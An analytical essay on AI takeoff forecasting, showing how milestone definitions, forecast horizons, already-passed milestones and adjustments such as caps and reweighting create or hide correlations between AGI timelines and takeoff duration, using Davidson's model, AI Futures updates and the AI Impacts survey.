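The comparison is rough, since the AI Futures curve covers only coding and has its own steepness. The effect of its ceiling also depends on how the forecaster places AC. If the forecaster uses horizons or revenue, they set the AC threshold first and the developers fit the curve to cross 100% there, so the ceiling affects only how much AI helps along the way. If the forecaster uses uplift, the AC threshold is wherever the curve crosses 100%. Raising the ceiling while keeping today's uplift and its growth rate fixed then changes the AC threshold, even though the forecaster hasn't changed any input explicitly about AC.

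## Measuring the same simulated futures with different milestones

A forecaster can also keep all of a model's inputs fixed and change only the milestones used to interpret its results. Davidson's Monte Carlo analysis allows this comparison because its published results measure the timing of the same simulated futures in five ways.

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) uses 10,000 simulation runs, each with its own date for every milestone. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces the website that presents the results.

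The median run reached full automation in 2043, but newer inputs give much earlier dates. The original model had effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year, while later data put the rate at about 12-fold. Using the faster rate moves the model's central date for full automation from about 2040 to late 2034. If we also assume that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research, the effective compute needed for AGI falls from 10^36 operations to about 2 × 10^32, and the date moves to late 2028. The 2023 dates are still useful for comparing milestones, because that only requires the dates to come from the same runs.

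### Five durations from one set of runs

The five measures are:

- **Economic tasks.** This is Davidson's main measure, the time from 20% to 100% automation.
- **AI research tasks.** The percentages are the same, but they count only tasks in software and hardware research and development.
- **Sub-AGI to AGI.** Takeoff starts with a system that the results label "powerful sub-AGI" and ends with AGI. AGI in this sense can't make up for a smaller training run by using more compute when it runs, whereas the automation milestones allow that.
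- **Cognitive output.** Takeoff lasts from the point where AI doubles cognitive output, which is roughly the rate of progress in software research, to the point where AI multiplies it by ten.
- **Economic growth.** Takeoff lasts while annual growth in world output rises from 5% to 20%. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, growth last exceeded 5% in 2006, and at 20% people would probably struggle to keep up with events.

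The next table gives the results in years. The durations cover only runs that reach full automation by 2100, and the published results don't include dates for the last two measures.

| Measure | Median start | Median end | Median duration | Fastest tenth of runs | Slowest tenth of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research tasks | 2036.7 | 2042.9 | 4.3 | 1.6 or less | 14.6 or more |
| Economic tasks | 2038.3 | 2043.3 | 2.9 | 0.8 or less | 12.5 or more |
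| Sub-AGI to AGI | 2038.8 | 2043.2 | 2.4 | 0.4 or less | 10.9 or more |
| Cognitive output | – | – | 2.1 | 0.7 or less | 8.6 or more |
| Economic growth | – | – | 2.4 | 0.7 or less | 12.2 or more |

In the first three rows, the later the takeoff starts, the shorter it is. The start dates span 2.1 years and the end dates less than five months, so each year of delay shortens the takeoff by about 11 months. If three people had reported these rows as their forecasts, with the start of takeoff as the timeline, we would find a correlation of almost exactly −1 between timeline and duration. Three points are very few, but we know the cause of the correlation because the runs are identical and only the start milestone changes.

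In the model, measuring AI research tasks instead of economic tasks has much the same effect as lowering the threshold, even though the two sets of tasks are different. In many runs, AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so AI can automate 20% of AI research tasks sooner. By the time it can automate 20% of economic tasks in those runs, it has already automated most AI research tasks and progress is much faster. Starting the measurement at 20% of economic tasks therefore leaves out the slower progress before that point.

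The choice of measure matters most for fast takeoffs. The median takeoff is about one and a half times as long for AI research tasks as for economic tasks, but the 10th percentile is twice as long and the 1st percentile is three times as long (0.9 years against 0.3). Interpolating between the published figures gives the chance of a takeoff lasting less than a year as about 2% for AI research tasks, 15% for economic tasks, 20% for cognitive output and for economic growth, and 22% for sub-AGI to AGI. Someone deciding whether to prepare for a takeoff of a few months could therefore get probabilities that differ by about a factor of ten from the same runs, depending on the measure.

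The analysis also gave a 74% probability of a slow takeoff under Christiano's definition, which depends on how quickly world output doubles. But the median takeoff lasted less than three years on four of the five measures.

### Davidson's own probabilities

Davidson adds about 10 percentage points to the model's chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly because AI capabilities might jump suddenly. Otherwise, he expects takeoff to last about 30% longer than the model predicts, because the model ignores delays such as the time needed to gather data and deploy AI. In a blog post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he gives one set of probabilities for economic tasks and another for AI research tasks. He also gives the probabilities he would assign for economic tasks if his median for the compute needed for AGI were 10^31 operations instead of 10^36. All three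 sets assume that AGI arrives by 2100.

| Takeoff lasts less than | Economic tasks | AI research tasks | Economic tasks, if AGI needs about 10^31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

Switching the milestone from economic tasks to AI research tasks lowers each of his probabilities by exactly as much as assuming AGI is 100,000 times cheaper to train raises it. The exact match is presumably a coincidence of rounding, but the two effects are about the same size.

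He explains the gap between the two sets by the order in which he expects automation to happen. Researchers have plenty of data for training AI to write code, AI research rarely involves handling physical objects, and researchers know their own tasks best and face fewer barriers to using AI for them. His cautious guess is that by the time AI could automate 20% of economic tasks, it could have automated 20% of AI research, which would speed that research up by a factor of about 1.3. A somewhat more aggressive guess is 40%, for a factor of 1.8. He says this reason for fast takeoff "goes away" if he counts from 20% automation of AI research instead. The speed-up still happens in the futures he is describing, but the longer count also includes the time before it.

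Davidson's median takeoff time is about 3 years for economic tasks and 5 years for AI research tasks, so anyone who quotes him as giving even odds of a takeoff shorter than three years should name the tasks. He also expects the use of AI to spread much more slowly than its capabilities grow. If AGI is aligned, meaning it pursues the goals people intend, he guesses that companies will take about ten years to go from deploying AI in 20% of economic tasks to deploying it in over 95%.

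### A real change seen through two measures

The model also contains real relationships between date and duration, and their measured size depends on the milestones too. For Open Philanthropy, Davidson reran the whole analysis with a median of about 10^31 operations for AGI. This changed the simulated world and brought the median date of full automation forward by almost ten years, to 2033.7.

| Measure | Median takeoff, original run | Median takeoff, cheaper AGI | Change | 20th percentile, original run | 20th percentile, cheaper AGI |
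|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic tasks | 2.9 | 1.7 | −41% | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| AI research tasks | 4.3 | 3.7 | −14% | 2.2 | 2.2 |

On both measures, the median takeoff is shorter in the world with earlier AGI. But the drop is twice as large in years, and three times as large in percentage terms, on the economic measure as on the AI research measure. At the 20th percentile, takeoff length on the AI research measure doesn't change, and at the 10th it gets slightly longer, from 1.6 to 1.7 years. Someone interested mainly in the fastest takeoffs could claim, depending on the measure they chose, that cheaper AGI makes takeoff much faster or that it makes no difference, without misreporting any numbers.

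### Median dates and median durations

The first table contains an apparent contradiction. For economic tasks, the median start is 2038.3 and the median end is 2043.3, which are 5.0 years apart, yet the median duration is 2.9 years. Both figures are correct. The median of a difference is usually not the difference of the medians, because the median start, the median end and the median duration can each come from a different run. Three invented runs are enough to show this:

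| Run | Start | End | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2036 | 2044 | 8 |
| 2 | 2038 | 2040 | 2 |
| 3 | 2042 | 2045 | 3 |
| Median | 2038 | 2044 | 3 |

The median dates are six years apart, but only one run has a takeoff longer than three years. This is possible because the two medians can come from different runs. In the notes to his results, Davidson gives a similar warning about another table, where the median run for hardware progress will generally not be the median run for software progress.

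Subtracting the median dates gives a longer takeoff than the median duration on all three measures that have dates. It gives 6.2 years instead of 4.3 for AI research tasks, 5.0 instead of 2.9 for economic tasks, and 4.4 instead of 2.4 from sub-AGI to AGI. Later starts go with shorter takeoffs by either calculation. But comparing one forecast's median duration with another's subtracted dates would be misleading. For example, the one-year gap between Kokotajlo's medians for the Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher isn't necessarily his median for the time between them.

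Averages mostly avoid the problem, because the average of a difference equals the difference of the averages when both cover the same runs. In Davidson's results, the average start for economic tasks is 2046.5, the average end is 2051.5, and the average duration is 5.1 years. The average duration is far above the median because some takeoffs are very long, and one takeoff in a hundred lasts 28 years or more.

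### Why the columns can't give a correlation

The published results list the quantiles of each quantity separately, so the figures in a row need not come from the same simulated future. At the 10th percentile, full automation arrives in 2029.6 and takeoff lasts 0.8 years. At the median the figures are 2043.3 and 2.9 years, and at the 80th percentile they are 2070.3 and 7.6 years. Although both figures rise from row to row, the rows don't show that early AGI always goes with fast takeoff.

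Every pair of columns would give the same impression, because each column is sorted from smallest to largest on its own. Suppose three runs end in 2030, 2040 and 2060, with takeoffs of one, three and eight years in some order. If the 2030 run has the one-year takeoff and the 2060 run has the eight-year takeoff, the correlation is strongly positive. Swapping those two durations makes it strongly negative but leaves the columns of quantiles unchanged.

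Three complete columns would contain more information than two. Since B = A + D, the variance of the end date is

Var(B) = Var(A) + Var(D) + 2 Cov(A, D)

so anyone who knew all three variances over the same runs could solve for the covariance. Davidson's columns don't allow this. They have only seven quantiles each, the latest dates appear only as "2100 or later", and the date columns include runs that the duration columns leave out.

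Davidson plotted individual runs, with the year of full automation on the horizontal axis and the years since 20% automation on the vertical axis. Plotting duration against end date should produce some correlation from the milestone definitions alone. Among runs that finish by 2100, interpolating between the quantiles gives a standard deviation of about 6 years for the duration and about 18 years for the end date. If the start date were unrelated to the duration, the correlation in the plot would be about 6/18, or 0.33, so a correlation of that size would not be evidence that early takeoffs are faster. His other plot replaces the date with the compute needed for AGI, which avoids this problem.

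### Repeating the exercise run by run

To measure the correlations properly, we need every run's dates, and the model's code is public. The instructions in Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model* tell users to copy a spreadsheet of inputs, set the values they want, and run a command called mc_analysis. A separate tab in the spreadsheet sets the correlations between inputs. From there, the exercise has five steps:

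1. Save one row for each run, containing the inputs it drew and the dates of all the start and end milestones. If a run never reaches a milestone, mark it as missing instead of filling in the last year of the simulation.
2. Calculate the five durations within each row, by subtracting that run's start date from its end date.
3. Choose the runs in which all the milestones have dates, and use the same runs for every measure. Otherwise, a difference between measures could come from a difference between samples.
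4. Correlate each duration with its own start date, its own end date and the date of AGI. Rank correlations, which use only the order of the values, are a sensible addition because a few very long takeoffs can dominate the ordinary kind.
5. Check that Cov(B, D) − Cov(A, D) equals Var(D) for each measure. If it doesn't, there is a mistake in the bookkeeping.

This produces fifteen correlations from one set of futures. If they differ in sign, then whether early AGI goes with fast takeoff depends on the milestones, even within a single model. If all fifteen are clearly positive, the choice among these milestones can't explain the sign, although it would still affect the size.

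Davidson built some of the correlation into the simulation by linking certain inputs when drawing them. Runs where AGI needs more compute tend to have a wider effective FLOP gap, and runs where it needs less tend to have faster growth in investment. Both links make early AGI go with fast takeoff. They are claims about the world, and Davidson gives reasons for them, so the correlation they produce isn't a definitional artifact. But the simulation isn't independent evidence for that correlation. Davidson suspects that he set the correlations between inputs too high. Rerunning the analysis with them set to zero would show how much they contribute.

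Anyone who does this should first try to reproduce the published medians, because versions of the model differ. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median AGI date of 2045 and a median takeoff of 3.6 years, while the published table gives 2043 and 2.9 years. The sampling may differ too. In the published analysis, all inputs except the compute needed for AGI stay between Davidson's conservative and aggressive values. According to the code's instructions, those values are the 5th and 95th percentiles of a distribution, so about a tenth of the draws would fall outside that range. That would widen the spread of both dates and durations, which could change the correlations even with the same milestones.

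## Checking the effects of today's date, forecast horizons and caps

Keeping only the simulation runs in which every milestone has a date makes different measures of takeoff comparable, but it excludes some futures. The choice of which futures to count can create a correlation between timelines and takeoff duration even when everyone agrees on the milestones. Today's date rules out some futures automatically, and forecasters rule out or change others when they choose a final year for the forecast or adjust a model's results.

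### Start milestones still ahead

A takeoff that hasn't begun can't last longer than the time left until its end milestone. Someone who expects that milestone in two years must therefore expect a takeoff of less than two years, while someone who expects it in 20 years can expect anything from a few days to two decades. Schubert's example, in which AGI arrives tomorrow, is the extreme case.

Suppose that the end milestone arrives 2, 6 or 12 years from now, that takeoff lasts 1, 5 or 10 years, and that all nine combinations are equally likely. Three of them would require takeoff to have started already. Without those three, the combinations are:

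| End milestone arrives in | Possible takeoffs | Average takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1 year | 1 year |
| 6 years | 1 or 5 years | 3 years |
| 12 years | 1, 5 or 10 years | 5.3 years |

Across all nine combinations, the end date and the duration are unrelated. If we add only the fact that takeoff hasn't started, three combinations are ruled out, and the two correlate at 0.50 across the remaining six.

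The AI Futures Project's most recent timelines are short enough for this to matter. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts that the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will probably arrive during 2027, and gives TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. If takeoff starts at SAR, as METR counts it, and SAR had not arrived by 10 November 2026, then TED-AI can arrive before 2028 only if it follows SAR by less than 14 months. If TED-AI arrives in 2035, the gap can be much longer, so early TED-AI will tend to go with fast takeoff in these forecasts whatever else the forecasters believe.

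Biologists have met the same problem. In *Cyton2*, Cheon, Kan and colleagues (2021) studied films of mouse immune cells dividing, and recorded when each family of cells last divided and when it died. In 69 families of one cell type, the two times correlated at 0.57. One mechanism might control both times, or the correlation might arise because a family can't divide after it dies, so an early death rules out a late last division. They examined this second explanation.

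The bound limits the length of takeoff only when the timeline ends at a milestone after takeoff starts. A forecaster who expects takeoff to start in one year can still expect it to last 30 years.

Researchers can detect the effect by plotting each run's takeoff duration against the number of years until its end milestone, with a line where the two are equal. If takeoff hasn't started, no run can be above the line, and a cluster of runs just below it shows that the bound is affecting the results. They can then recalculate the correlation using only runs that end further in the future than almost any takeoff lasts. If takeoffs rarely exceed ten years, for example, these are the runs that end more than ten years from now. The bound can't explain any correlation that remains. Forecasts with very short timelines may have few such runs, in which case they provide little evidence about whether AI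 that arrives early also develops faster.

### Start milestones already passed

Once the start milestone has happened, its date A is fixed, so the duration D = B − A differs from the end date B only by a constant. The correlation between B and D is then exactly 1 in any model, and across any group of forecasters who agree on when takeoff started. The correlation between A and D is undefined because A no longer varies.

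The correlation between end date and duration approaches 1 gradually as the start date becomes more certain. In the earlier example, where start dates and durations were independent and had standard deviations of 3 and 2 years, the correlation was 0.55. It rises to 0.89 if the standard deviation of the start dates falls to 1 year, and to 0.99 if it falls to 3 months. Forecasts will therefore show a stronger link between timelines and takeoff as the start milestone gets closer, even if nobody learns anything about the pace of AI.

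Several start milestones may already be in the past:

- **AGI.** This starts a takeoff on Bostrom's definition. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither of them gave a definition or a threshold, and there is no generally accepted test. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, still puts AGI in 2028 or 2029, as Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports.
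- **20% automation of AI research.** This starts a takeoff on Davidson's measure for AI research tasks. Kwa's estimate for January 2026 was that AI had automated 25–50% of AI research. Davidson counts the tasks that AI could readily automate, which should presumably be at least as many as it has automated already.
- **Adequacy in AI research.** Planned Obsolescence uses this name for the first point at which AI could make any progress in AI research without people. Its author, Ajeya Cotra, thought this was probably still ahead but said she wouldn't be totally shocked to learn that it had passed. She also thought it would be hard to notice, since no company would hand its research over to AI that could barely do it.
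- **"Dramatic acceleration".** This is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and Cotra, who works there, said the threshold seemed to have been crossed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes her.

The evidence is strongest for the automation of AI research, since the bottom of Kwa's range is already above Davidson's threshold. The claims about AGI are weaker evidence because they don't define AGI, so we can't check them, but they still determine how the people who make them measure takeoff.

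For instance, Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, said in October 2026 that superintelligence could be 12 to 18 months away, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). Someone who accepts both his forecast and Huang's claim expects a takeoff of 13 to 19 months, and each month's delay in superintelligence makes that takeoff a month longer. Someone who accepts Turner's forecast and Hassabis's date for AGI would expect superintelligence to arrive before AGI or at about the same time, which suggests that Turner and Hassabis mean different things by these terms.

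People even disagree about whether the end milestone has passed. After an Anthropic mathematician announced in November that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, Elon Musk said that superintelligence had arrived. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that we still don't have fully self-driving cars, though most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in 20 hours. If both Huang and Musk were right, Bostrom's takeoff would have lasted less than three months, and there would be no correlation to calculate because neither milestone would be left to forecast.

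One can detect this effect by counting the forecasts or runs in which the start milestone comes before the forecast date and analysing them separately. In that group, a correlation of 1 between duration and end date only reflects subtracting a fixed start date from the end date. If the date of a past milestone is uncertain, as with adequacy, the correlation will be slightly below 1, which makes the problem easier to miss. The spread of the start dates is a better warning sign, because duration and end date will be highly correlated whenever the start dates vary much less than the durations.

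### Forecasts that stop at 2100

Most models and many surveys stop at a final year and leave out takeoffs that haven't finished by then, which removes long takeoffs that start late. Suppose that takeoff starts in 2030 or 2095 and lasts 2 or 10 years, that the start date and duration are independent, and that all four combinations are equally likely.

| Start | Duration | End | Finished by 2100? |
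|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2 years | 2032 | Yes |
| 2030 | 10 years | 2040 | Yes |
| 2095 | 2 years | 2097 | Yes |
| 2095 | 10 years | 2105 | No |

Among the runs that finish by 2100, takeoffs that start early last six years on average and takeoffs that start late last two. Counting only these runs, instead of all four, lowers the correlation between start date and duration from zero to −0.50 and the correlation between end date and duration from 0.12 to −0.40.

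The horizon therefore associates short timelines with slow takeoff, the opposite of the usual claim. Davidson's takeoff probabilities are conditional on AGI arriving by 2100, and about one in nine of his simulation runs doesn't reach full automation by then. Dropping those runs should weaken a positive correlation between timelines and takeoff duration, so it can't explain why such a correlation appears.

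A closer horizon causes the same problem. A forecast made at the end of 2026 "conditional on AGI by 2030" leaves out every takeoff that won't finish within about three years. If the start milestone hasn't been reached yet, a takeoff that starts later in that period must be shorter to finish in time.

#### The same problem in survival analysis

Medical statisticians call a closely related problem induced dependent censoring. A study that follows patients through a series of events, such as successive cancers, eventually ends, which censors any later events. A patient whose first cancer comes late has less time left in the study, so the study is less likely to observe a long gap before the second. The start of takeoff corresponds to the first cancer, its end to the second, and 2100 to the end of the study.

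*Bayesian estimation of a semiparametric recurrent event model* (2018) studies this in families with Li-Fraumeni syndrome, an inherited condition that causes multiple cancers. It explains that even if the end of follow-up is unrelated to the dates of the cancers, it can be related to the gaps between them when those gaps are related to each other. Ignoring this can make the second and later gaps look too short. To check how serious the problem was, the paper estimated the correlation between the first two gaps with a method that allows for censoring. The result, −0.017, was statistically significant but very weak.

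The invented example should be an easy case because the start date and duration are independent. Scheike points out in *Gap Time Modeling* that censoring is no problem when the waiting times are independent and have the same distribution. The false correlation appears because the forecaster deletes the unfinished run instead of censoring it. If they record it as "more than five years", half of the takeoffs that start in 2030 last more than five years, as do half of those that start in 2095, so the apparent difference disappears.

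When the start date and the duration really are related, recording unfinished runs may not be enough. *Nonparametric Marginal Analysis of Recurrent Events Data under Competing Risks* (2017) corrects for this by giving more weight to the gaps between events that were less likely to be observed. This works because studies follow some patients for longer than others. A simulation that stops every run in 2100 contains no completed ten-year takeoffs that start in 2095, so the correction has none to give more weight to.

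The most reliable remedy is to run the simulation for longer. Running the invented example to 2110 brings back the missing run and returns the correlation between start date and duration to zero. If that isn't possible, forecasters can adapt a method that *Matching with time‐dependent treatments* describes for medical studies. Researchers who want to follow patients for a set number of years after treatment include only those who started treatment early enough. Similarly, to compare takeoffs over ten years with a horizon of 2100, a forecaster would keep only the runs that start by 2090 and count any longer takeoff as "ten years or more". The results may not apply to later starts, and in the example this method would leave only the 2030 runs, with nothing to compare them with.

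An analyst can detect the effect by counting the runs that start takeoff but don't finish it, then recalculating the correlation with the horizon moved to 2080 and then 2060. If the correlation becomes more negative as the horizon moves closer, the cutoff probably causes part of it.

### Caps, floors and reweighting

Forecasters often adjust a model's results because they think it leaves something out. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, each adjusted the AI Futures Model's results. Halstead made three changes that affect the relationship between timelines and takeoff, which he measured from the Automated Coder (AC) to TED-AI:

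1. **A cap.** The model doesn't include AI speeding up the design and production of hardware, which Halstead thinks would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely. For each run, he drew a maximum length at random from four equally likely options: two years, five years, ten years and no limit.
2. **A floor.** Real AI research has more steps that must happen one after another than the model does, so he gave each run a 25% chance of having a minimum takeoff of six months.
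3. **New weights.** The model gave AC a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and a nearly 90% chance by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%, then reweighted the runs to match.

#### The cap and the floor

On average, the cap shortens a three-year takeoff to 2.75 years and a 12-year takeoff to 7.25 years. Half of all takeoffs longer than five years are still that long with the cap, so anyone who thinks such long takeoffs are quite unlikely may want a stricter cap, depending on how common they were in the model before the cap.

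Halstead draws the cap without looking at the date of AC. If AC's date and the length of takeoff are unrelated, they therefore stay unrelated. If late AC goes with slow takeoff, the cap weakens the relationship, because it takes more years off the long takeoffs. Four invented runs, all equally likely, show by how much:

| AC arrives in | Takeoff in the model | Average with the cap | Average with the cap and floor |
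|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.25 years | 0.25 years | 0.31 years |
| 2 years | 4 years | 3.5 years | 3.5 years |
| 8 years | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 8 years | 12 years | 7.25 years | 7.25 years |

When AC arrives late, takeoff lasts an average of 4.9 years longer before the adjustments and 2.7 years longer after them. The correlation between AC's date and the length of takeoff falls from 0.54 to 0.42, almost entirely because of the cap. The floor affects only takeoffs shorter than six months, and only a quarter of those.

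A forecaster could instead allow for hardware by making every takeoff 30% shorter, which would leave the correlation with AC's date at 0.54. So two people who agree that the model ignores hardware could find different correlations by correcting for it in different ways.

The cap is a claim about the world, and if that claim is right, the weaker correlation is a reasonable consequence. The assumption that the cap doesn't depend on when AC arrives is less certain. If the world has more chip factories and robots by 2035, AI might speed up hardware production sooner after AC. The late runs should then have tighter caps, which would weaken the correlation further.

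#### Reweighting the runs

Halstead's new weights leave each run unchanged, but they nearly double the importance of runs in which AC arrives after January 2035 and reduce the importance of runs in which it arrives before January 2030. Because the weights depend only on AC's date, they can't create a correlation between that date and the length of takeoff, but they can strengthen an existing one by spreading out the dates.

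For example, suppose AC arrives in 2028, 2032 or 2040, with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. Suppose the average takeoff is 2, 3 and 5 years respectively, with a standard deviation of 2 years around each average. The correlation between AC's date and the length of takeoff is then 0.42. Changing the probabilities to 60%, 20% and 20% raises the correlation to 0.50 and the average takeoff from 2.5 years to 2.8. A forecaster who adjusts only the probabilities of AC's dates, because AC may take longer than the model predicts, will therefore also report slower takeoffs and a stronger correlation.

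Reweighting by the date of TED-AI is riskier, because that date depends on how long takeoff lasts. Suppose AC arrives in 2 or 8 years and takeoff independently lasts 1 or 7 years. Doubling the weight of the run with the latest TED-AI then creates a correlation of 0.17 between AC's date and the length of takeoff.

#### Filters and conditions

In their November update, Lifland and colleagues also discarded the runs that didn't fit new evidence. They took METR's findings about Anthropic to mean that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%. Among the runs that matched the 1.7-times speed-up, the median date for SAR was February 2027. When the group also required a 1.2-times speed-up in May 2026, the median moved later,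 because the remaining runs had slower growth in AI's contribution.

Filtering by evidence is a sensible way to update a forecast, but it can change the correlation without changing the underlying relationship, because a run's speed-up in 2026 affects both when SAR arrives and what happens afterwards. The correlation is also less certain because the filtered sample is small. At Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 40 in every 1,000 runs reach a speed-up of 1.7.

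The August update also made explicit that the group's forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. Excluding pauses before takeoff makes a positive correlation stronger, because such delays weaken any correlation. Excluding pauses during takeoff weakens the correlation with the end date, because those pauses both delay the end milestone and lengthen the takeoff. Which effect is larger depends on when governments would be most likely to step in.

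Forecasters can detect the effects of these adjustments by saving each run's original dates and recalculating the correlation after every step. If they publish only the final results, a cap like Halstead's may still be visible as clusters of takeoffs lasting exactly two, five or ten years. To check reweighting, they can compare takeoffs with and without the weights among runs in which AC arrives at about the same time. Weights based on AC's date shouldn't change the results within such a group, so if the results do change, the weights must depend on something else.

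## Comparing forecasters who define AGI differently

Forecasters usually define AGI differently from one another, whereas every run of a simulation uses the same definition, whatever caps or weights a forecaster applies afterwards.

Suppose Ana and Ben both expect AI capability to rise by 2 orders of magnitude a year, and both call a system superintelligent when it is 10 orders of magnitude above today's level. Ana sets the threshold for AGI at 4 orders of magnitude above today's level, and Ben sets it at 8. Ana therefore forecasts AGI in two years and a three-year takeoff from AGI to superintelligence, while Ben forecasts AGI in four years and a one-year takeoff. Their forecasts differ only because they define AGI differently. Carla defines AGI as Ana does, but she expects capability to rise by only 1 order of magnitude a year.

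| Forecaster | Growth a year | AGI threshold | AGI arrives in | Superintelligence arrives in | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 4 | 2 years | 5 years | 3 years |
| Ben | 2 | 8 | 4 years | 5 years | 1 year |
| Carla | 1 | 4 | 4 years | 10 years | 6 years |

Ben and Carla give the same date for AGI, but Ben expects superintelligence one year later and Carla expects it six years later. Under Ana's definition of AGI, Ana and Ben expect AGI in two years and a three-year takeoff, while Carla expects AGI in four years and a six-year takeoff. Under Ben's definition, Ana and Ben expect AGI in four years and a one-year takeoff, while Carla expects AGI in eight years and a two-year takeoff. Carla's numbers are twice as large as the others' under either definition because she expects slower AI progress, a disagreement that remains whichever definition they share.

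The different definitions also hide the link between date and duration. In the table, the three people's AGI dates and takeoff durations correlate at 0.11. Under either shared definition, whoever expects AGI later also expects a longer takeoff.

Adding each person's takeoff time to their time until AGI gives their forecast for superintelligence. Ana and Ben both expect it in five years, so they may disagree only about the definition of AGI, although they could also expect different paths that happen to end at the same time. Carla expects it in ten years, so she must disagree with them about the pace of AI or about what superintelligence means.

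### Short AGI timelines and a slow transformation

Many people now seem to share Ana's view that AGI will come early and transform the world much later. In a post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that even people who are relatively sceptical of catastrophic risk from AI now often expect AGI within five or ten years, and some think it has already arrived. She suspects that many of them also expect AI to take a very long time to transform the world. She thinks the remaining disagreement about risk is still mostly about timelines, but to this transformation rather than to AGI.

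Cotra thinks people who expect AGI soon predict a slower climb to radical superintelligence partly because they define AGI more weakly. Those who expect it in a year or two are disproportionately likely to have a milder kind of AGI in mind, which exaggerates how long they think the climb will take. The rest of the difference could come from beliefs about diffusion, the time organisations take to adopt a technology that already works. Her post gives no figures for either part.

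The Astral Codex Ten post *My AI Opinions* forecasts AI capability and adoption separately. It defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. It then defines a "diffusion gap", which runs from that point until AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs, and gives a 25% chance that this gap is shorter than three years and a 50% chance that it is shorter than ten. The ten-year figure is half the time that personal computers took to go from invaluable for most jobs to present in most jobs, which was about 20 years. The post halves it because AI has so far spread faster than the computer on nearly every measure.

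With his two milestones, we can split anyone's gap between AGI and transformation. Suppose someone says that AGI will arrive in 2027 and that AI will do half of all knowledge work in 2044. The split depends on when they think AI could do 90% of those jobs:

| AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs in | Years due to a weak definition of AGI | Years due to diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0 | 17 |
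| 2034 | 7 | 10 |
| 2042 | 15 | 2 |

The forecaster in the first row uses a demanding definition of AGI and expects very slow adoption. The forecaster in the last row expects companies to adopt capable AI almost immediately, but has a long wait between AGI and transformation because they call a much weaker system AGI. Both forecasts can be summarized as "AGI in 2027, transformation in the 2040s", even though they call for different policies.

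Sceptics may also expect AI to speed up research less, whatever their definition of AGI or their view of how quickly it would spread. Cotra asks readers to suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and to estimate how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make each year. On the fast view, AI improves its own software for some months, then takes months, weeks or days to produce technology that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, AI also has to automate the physical side of its own production, so the world becomes unrecognizable within years. Cotra suspects that most sceptics expect research to go modestly faster, or only to keep its earlier pace instead of stagnating.

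Everyone who answers this question is thinking about the same system, so different definitions of AGI can't explain why their answers differ. A sceptic who answers "about one year a year" is expressing a belief about how much intelligence can do, and would still hold that belief after adopting the strictest definition of AGI.

### Two dates for automating everything

Even one survey can produce dates for human-level AI that differ by decades. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts ran the survey in October 2023, with two versions of the question:

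- High-level machine intelligence exists when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047.
- Full automation of labour arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. The forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2116.

Grace and colleagues calculated both dates by fitting a probability curve to each person's answers, averaging the curves, and taking the year in which the average reached 50%. People usually call these dates medians, but neither is the date of the middle respondent.

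The definitions don't support reading the 69 years between the 2047 forecast for tasks and the 2116 forecast for occupations as AI researchers' estimate of how long takeoff will last. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply should already be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. Grace and colleagues call the result surprising for this reason. Both questions also told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, so the gap isn't supposed to include the time the technology takes to spread.

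It is also unlikely that any respondent gave both dates. The question about tasks had 1,714 respondents and the one about occupations had 774. Most questions went to random subsets of the sample, and AI Impacts says that only some participants were asked about tasks. So the 69 years is probably a difference between two groups, and perhaps nobody in either group expects a gap that long. The dates for a 10% chance are only ten years apart, 2027 and 2037.

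The strongest evidence comes from the same survey's direct questions about takeoff. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions two years after high-level machine intelligence, and a 60% chance that it would be 30 years after, which is 2077 if high-level machine intelligence arrives in 2047. If AI could not do every occupation until 2116, it would be vastly better than humans at every profession for about four decades before then.

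Grace and colleagues suggest several possible causes of the gap but don't know which are right. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to become automatable. Thinking through examples may have made them more cautious. They may also have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations, or counted adoption despite instructions not to.

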